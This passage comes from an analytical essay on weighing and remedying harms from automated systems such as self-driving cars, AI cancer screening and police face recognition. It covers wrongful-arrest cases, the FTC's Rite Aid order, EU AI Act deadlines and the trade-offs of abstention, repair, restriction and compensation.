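FSD prevents 280 collisions overall but nearly triples collisions in fog, and the average shows only the overall benefit. An average can also hide harm to a group of people. If AI-assisted screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women on most machines but only 3.5 on a machine that serves a tenth of them, the programme would still find 6.1 on average, well above the 5.0 found without AI. The women sent to that machine would nevertheless be worse off than before.

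The defence also uses the wrong baseline for deciding whether to fix the fog problem. It compares FSD with manual driving, which is the right baseline for deciding whether people should have FSD at all. The baseline for the repair decision is FSD with the problem fixed, and compared with that, leaving the problem unfixed causes 27 collisions per billion miles. The 280 collisions that FSD prevents don't offset those 27, because FSD would still prevent them after the repair. This rule already applies to car makers. Jiao and colleagues' examples of harm to children include a Waymo taxi that failed to stop for a school bus. Waymo recalled its software over that fault in December 2025, although its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

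It also matters who benefits and who is harmed. In the table, most of the people spared are in clear air, while the extra victims are in fog and include pedestrians who never chose to use the system. With police face searches, the two groups barely overlap. Crime victims benefit when police find the right suspect, but a stranger with a similar face can go to jail when police identify the wrong person.

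Nobody has established the net benefit of those searches. HMICFRS found that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from them, according to Biometric Update. Police often cite arrests, but some of those suspects would have been caught anyway. A senior officer told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods costs 53.9% more than one with live cameras. A Metropolitan Police spokesperson confirmed to Wilding that the calculation included officers' hours but left out the cost of the technology and the offences the arrests were for.

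Critics of police face searches also lack a baseline, because police arrest innocent people without the software too. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to roughly 70% of the American convictions that DNA evidence has since overturned. A wrongful arrest after a face search is news partly because the software is new. If investigators replaced every face search with a witness and a book of photographs, the number of wrongful arrests might rise. To find out, someone would have to compare how many of the people arrested turned out to be innocent in similar cases with and without a face search, and no police force has published such a comparison.

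### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to spending time counting harm is that people die in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the effects of allowing self-driving cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than human drivers, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Experience with early cars also helps improve later ones.

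The same calculation works for breast screening. At MASAI's rates, a service that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening if it delayed AI for a year. Radiologists would still find some of these at the next round, and some might never have caused harm. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a stricter measure, and the delay could lead to anything from about 60 more of these to about 30 fewer. A year's delay would therefore probably cause some harm, but how much is uncertain.

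A short delay does much less harm, and it can prevent a lot. In London, Kelly and colleagues discovered after only about two weeks of silent running that their AI system's thresholds were out of date. With a two-week delay, the imaginary service would lose five or six earlier diagnoses. If the service had gone live with those thresholds and without a panel to review the extra cases, it would have called back several thousand healthy women in a year.

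The argument from delay also holds only where the system is safer than the baseline. In the invented table it is safer in clear air, so every month without FSD means more collisions in those conditions. In fog it does worse than a human driver, so drivers lose nothing by waiting for it. Kalra and Groves modelled cars that were safer on average, and a regulator can't tell from an average which of these two situations applies to a particular road.

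## Choosing a response: repair, restrict, compensate or withdraw

When an assessor finds that an automated car drives worse than a human in fog, someone has to decide how to respond. The company could retrain the software, change a threshold, add a sensor or make the system hand over control sooner. It could also keep the system off foggy roads, require a second check of its output, warn people about it, or withdraw it. Most of these responses reduce one harm but increase another, often for different people.

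### Repairing the system

Retraining makes sense when the training images lacked a condition that the system encounters in use, and it sometimes works quickly. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study, found that commercial programs often misjudged the sex of dark-skinned women. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Microsoft then rebalanced its training data and greatly improved its results for Black women.

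Collecting the missing images takes more than matching the number of faces in each group. One set of training photographs had equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. In some experiments, balanced data still left gaps between men and women or between races. Retraining also can't help when an image lacks the information the system needs. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after a face search with a grainy image of a hooded, partly covered face, and he spent 17 months in jail.

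Changing the threshold takes minutes and needs no new images. But it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, and somebody can reverse it just as quickly, as British police chiefs did within weeks. Many users also never change the default. When the ACLU used Amazon's face recognition program to compare members of Congress with a set of mugshots, it got 28 false matches at the default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work. That is a fair criticism of the test, but a police department that kept the default would have used the same threshold as the ACLU.

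An extra sensor can detect what a camera misses if the software uses it well. It is mostly a remedy for future car models, because adding radar to cars already on the road would require a workshop visit for each one, while a software update can reach them overnight. An extra sensor can't help with a police face search, because the crime is over and police have only the picture.

### The cost of abstention

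Suppose a system misreads 50 of 1,000 patients' images. Its developer then sets it to give no reading for the 200 images with the lowest confidence scores and to send those patients to a specialist.

| Outcome for 1,000 patients | Answers everyone | Refuses 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| Right result the same day | 950 | 790 |
| Wrong result | 50 | 10 |
| Waiting for a specialist | 0 | 200 |

The error rate among patients who get an answer falls from 5% to 1.25%, and a vendor would probably advertise that figure. But for every wrong result prevented, five people wait for a specialist, and four of them would have had a right result straight away. If the specialist can see them the next morning, the benefit far outweighs the delay.

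If the wait is long, refusing can delay more treatment than it speeds up. Say that 30 of the 200 refused patients have the disease, and that the system would have found it in 15 of them and missed it in the other 15. The missed patients would have had to wait for their next screening, 12 months later. If the specialist takes t months, refusing saves the second group 15 × (12 − t) months of delay and costs the first group 15 × t months. The two are equal when t is six months. In general, refusing reduces the total delay only if

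t < T × m / (m + c)

where T is the time to the next screening, m is the number of refused patients whose disease the system would have missed, and c is the number whose disease it would have found. (Refusing also prevents 25 false alarms in this example, but it keeps 170 healthy people waiting.)

The wait also depends on how many people the system refuses. If 1,000 patients come each month, the system refuses 200 and the specialists can see only 130 of them, the queue grows by 70 a month. After three months the wait is still under two months, so a short pilot would not reveal the problem. After a year there are 840 people in the queue, the wait is about six and a half months, and the clinic would do less harm by letting the system answer. The clinic could avoid this by limiting refusals to 13% of images or by hiring more specialists.

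Delay is usually the worse harm when treatment loses its value quickly. If a system abstains on a scan for suspected stroke, the scan should go to the top of a radiologist's list. A car at 70 mph has nobody to refer the case to, so it has to slow down instead.

A wrong result is usually worse when someone will act on it in a way that is hard to undo, with no urgent need to do so. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested a man more than four months after somebody had tried to cash a bad cheque. They could have taken a few more days to telephone his employer with almost no harm to the investigation.

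### Changing how people use it

An operator can limit where the software runs without changing it. This works best when staff can recognise the failing condition beforehand, for example a make of scanner on which the system misses too many cancers. Among American states, Maryland allows police face searches only for specific serious crimes, and Montana and Utah require a warrant. San Francisco and Boston have banned police use of face recognition.

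Police can get around limits on face recognition. The Federation of American Scientists describes a detective whose surveillance picture was too poor to produce a result, so he searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom he thought the suspect resembled. Police under a ban can also rely on another department's search. Fargo's police had no face recognition software when they arrested Angela Lipps, and relied on a search by a neighbouring department.

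Requiring corroboration protects people from errors whatever their cause, including those the developer doesn't know about. But staff may skip it or accept evidence that only looks independent. New York's police treat a match as a lead and have a special unit to review searches. They still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him from a line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Detroit now requires corroborating evidence before a suspect from a face search goes into a line-up. That order is better because a witness may pick a lookalike based on the same resemblance that produced the software's match.

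Telling people about an output that affects them prevents few errors by itself, but it lets them object and reveals errors that nobody would otherwise count. Warnings to the people using the system are much weaker. Clearview AI states on its reports that the results are not admissible in court. Cleveland detectives left out both that warning and their use of the software when they requested a search warrant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*.

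Withdrawing a system ends its benefits as well as its errors. Police in New Delhi have used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and a blind person alone with a medicine packet may have to guess what it is without an app, even an imperfect one. Withdrawal is the right response when the people who bear the risk would be better off without the system and no less drastic remedy would change that. It is also reasonable when an operator doesn't know how often the system is wrong and will not find out.

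### The dispute over technical repair

People who favour technical repair can point to rapid progress. In US government tests, the share of people the best algorithm missed in mugshot searches fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that those tests had helped the company find and reduce gaps between racial groups. On this view, harm comes mostly from bad software and untested conditions, and will shrink as software and testing improve.

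Some companies cut the ratio between groups' error rates within two or three years, while others made no progress or got worse. As of March 2025, the best algorithm's false positive rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Estimates for such narrow groups are noisy, and mislabelled photographs can inflate them, but a gap this large is unlikely to be only noise.

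The other side holds that harm comes from how institutions use an output. Some who take this view are optimistic, including a commentator quoted by the Federation who calls it "stunningly easy" to write rules that remove most of the risk, for example by requiring extra confirmation. The Federation itself is less confident, because people tend to fail on the same hard faces as the software and are worse at recognising faces of races other than their own. It concludes that rules on use are easier to introduce soon than unbiased software, and that having a person check the result is not enough.

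A more accurate tool may also do more harm, because people use it more. In those government tests, error rates have roughly halved every two years. By mid-2024, police searches with Clearview had doubled in a year, to 2 million. If both trends continued for two years, police would run four times as many searches at half the error rate, and so get twice as many errors. Neither trend is guaranteed, and the tests use much better pictures than most investigations do. Where a government uses face recognition to track a minority or find its critics, as China has with the Uyghurs, greater accuracy increases the harm.

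One way to sort the cases is by whether a correct output would have prevented the harm, and then by whether a sound procedure would have prevented it.

| Case | Correct output | Sound procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Police detain four pupils over a bag of crisps | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |
| Police jail Angela Lipps over bank thefts | Unclear, because the forged card may have shown her own face | Would have prevented it |
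| Police jail a Jacksonville supermarket manager | Would not, because the software found the right face | Would have prevented it |
| A blind person takes the wrong dose | Would have prevented it | Would rarely help, because nobody else sees the label |
| A government identifies a peaceful protester | Would not, because the match is the harm | Only a rule against the search would help |

The case for repair is strongest for the wrong dose and for missed cancers, where no alert prompts anyone to look again. Police searches present the strongest case for changing institutions. In the crisps case, either repair or institutional change would have been enough to prevent the harm, so arguing about which failure was the real cause is not very useful. The school system can't retrain the gun detector, but it can immediately change who receives an alert, while the vendor can reduce false alarms in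 every school that uses the product.

### The Kentucky ruling

Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the Florence cheque case, is the Nebraska resident missing from the ACLU's April list. The fullest account of his case is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, published by the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial. In August 2024 a man with a forged Texas licence tried to cash a cheque at a bank. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the security footage through a face recognition program, which linked it to a mugshot of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in someone else's name. Judging by the images in the case file, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair but otherwise looked little alike.

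Kilmer said in a sworn statement that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. A court issued a warrant, and police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025. He spent 15 days in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to end Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. He wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

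A warrant normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly made false or misleading statements to obtain it and there would have been no good reason to arrest without them. Without the vague sentence about tools, Kilmer's statement described a crime but did not connect Osorio to it. Under the policy of Kilmer's department, a face match could not justify an arrest without further investigation.

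Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which shields American officials from damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. He argued that no earlier case had forbidden relying on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that some conduct is so obviously unlawful that no precedent is needed. He compared relying on face recognition alone to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by had robbed a bank. He accepted that the software is probably more reliable than the toy.

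For this ruling, Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still get immunity later, depending on the evidence. The ruling does not bind other federal judges. It also depends partly on what the detective left out, so a case might end differently if an officer disclosed the face search and a judge signed the warrant anyway.

An earlier case in the same federal circuit shows that little corroboration can be enough. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), U.S. District Judge Judith Levy ruled for the detective. She called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons", Michigan Public (2025) reports, but found that Woodruff had not shown that the detective lacked good grounds.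 The victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up after a face search produced her photograph, whereas Kilmer's sworn statement mentioned no witness who had identified Osorio. If courts accept such a line-up as corroboration, a rule against uncorroborated matches will prevent only the most careless arrests.

Hiding a face search can also harm the victims of the crime. In the Cleveland case, the killer's face was not visible on film, so police searched with footage of somebody of similar build recorded six days later. The search led them to Qeyeon Tolbert, and they found a gun in his home. The trial judge threw out the evidence. An appeals court has told him to reconsider because he had not properly stated his reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize Facial Recognition Tech in Warrant, Ohio Court Orders*. If Tolbert is guilty, the incomplete warrant request may deny the victim's family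 a conviction.

### The Rite Aid order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than any of these courts. Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the company never asked how accurate the software was, filled its database with tens of thousands of images, many of them poor, and got thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, including an 11-year-old girl, ordered them out or called the police.

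Anyone who had compared the times and places of the alerts would have seen that many had to be wrong, even without knowing who the customers were. The system matched customers with people whom staff had added to the database thousands of miles away, and flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any models it had built from them. If it ever uses a biometric surveillance system again, it must

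- test it before use and every year, in conditions that closely match those in the shops
- measure whether errors fall more often on some groups
- record, for each output, whether it was wrong and what staff did about it
- remove a stored image once it has caused two wrong outputs
- stop using the system if it lacks reliable evidence of accuracy, or cannot promptly remove a substantial risk to customers.

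Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to Alder, the company replied that the system was a pilot in a limited number of shops and that it had ended the pilot before the investigation began. The FTC says there were hundreds of shops. The order binds only one company, but it is the most detailed official description so far of what careful use would involve. Its last requirement is the most valuable, because most policies on face recognition don't specify when to stop using it.

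### European duties and vehicle recalls

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance for whole categories of system. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and to resist adversarial inputs. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using certain high-risk systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

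| System | Duties now start |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as police face searches | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need outside approval, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on sale or in use by then | When their design changes significantly |
| Such older systems, if meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

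The provision in the third row gives companies a reason not to redesign old models, even to fix a robustness failure, because a redesigned model may have to meet all the rules, while an unchanged one stays outside them. Cars come under separate vehicle law, which is due to adopt similar requirements later.

Article 27 applies to the listed uses but not to medical devices. A supermarket that scans shoppers' faces would probably not have to write an assessment, though data protection law restricts such scanning. An assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, how often and for how long, who could be affected, the risks to them, the human oversight, and the plan if something goes wrong. It does not have to include an error rate measured on the organisation's own images.

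A carmaker that finds a safety defect in cars sold in the United States must notify the owners and fix it for free, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check whether the fix works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the cars a software update. Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

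When an American police force learns that its face recognition software makes more errors on some groups, it does not generally have to trace the people it has already investigated. More than a dozen states have laws on face recognition or related tools, but there is no consistent national framework, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*.

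### What makes an impact assessment checkable

An outsider can check an assessment, such as one of a police face search, only if it contains claims that could turn out to be false.

| Subject | Claim nobody can check | Claim somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | "Members of the public" | Number of photographs in the database and searches a month, by group |
| Errors | "The software is highly accurate" | Both identification rates at the threshold in use, on CCTV stills, with the number of people tested |
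| Human review | "A trained officer reviews every match" | Share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers caught last year |
| Harm so far | "No known wrongful arrests" | Arrests after a search, how many suspects the police later cleared, and how they looked for mistakes |
| Alternative | "Searches save time" | Results in similar cases without a face search |
| Stopping | "We will keep this under review" | The error rate at which searches stop, and the name of the person who stops them |

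The assessment also needs a date, a software version and a list of changes that would invalidate it, such as a new algorithm, a larger database or a different source of pictures. Publishing the threshold seems unlikely to help criminals, as police forces may fear, because people caught on CCTV can't adjust their faces to score below it. If a force still wants to keep the threshold secret, an independent auditor could check it.

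### How people can contest an output, and who pays

In September 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger's face to that of a man it had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* recounts that a police officer rang his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. The officer suspected that someone at the licensing office was part of a conspiracy, but has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

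Killinger could object, but nobody present treated his documents as stronger evidence than the match. A right to contest an output therefore needs a rule about what evidence overrides the output. Here, a valid licence should have been enough, at least until someone found a specific reason to doubt it. A person in custody also needs to know that software was involved and to see the picture the police searched with, the other candidates and their scores. Maryland meets part of this need by requiring police to tell defence lawyers about a face search.

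The speed of a response also matters. Under the FTC order, Rite Aid would have to acknowledge a complaint within seven days and answer it within another 30. That is reasonable for a customer banned from a shop, but too slow for someone in jail. Osorio was released on bail after 15 days, three weeks before a 37-day deadline would have passed.

Compensation comes later still, and unevenly. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Detroit paid $300,000 in 2024 to another man it had wrongly arrested, and had offered to settle with Woodruff before she lost her case. Kamani (2026), in *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, records a settlement of $110,000 for a third person. The city, and so its taxpayers, fund these settlements, not the software company. The FTC's summary of the Rite Aid order mentions no payment to customers. New EU product liability rules, for products sold after 9 December 2026, treat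 software as a product. They could help an injured pedestrian claim from a manufacturer, but they do not cover the loss of liberty that follows a wrongful arrest.

Compensation can also push institutions to be careful, if they have to pay it often enough. Suppose that one in 500 arrests after a face search is wrongful, and each wrongful arrest costs the city $200,000. That averages $400 per arrest after a face search, enough to pay for several hours of checking alibis and bank records. If only one victim in ten finds out about the search and wins a settlement, the average falls to $40 and skipping the checks becomes cheaper. Requiring police to tell people about the search would raise the average cost without larger payments.
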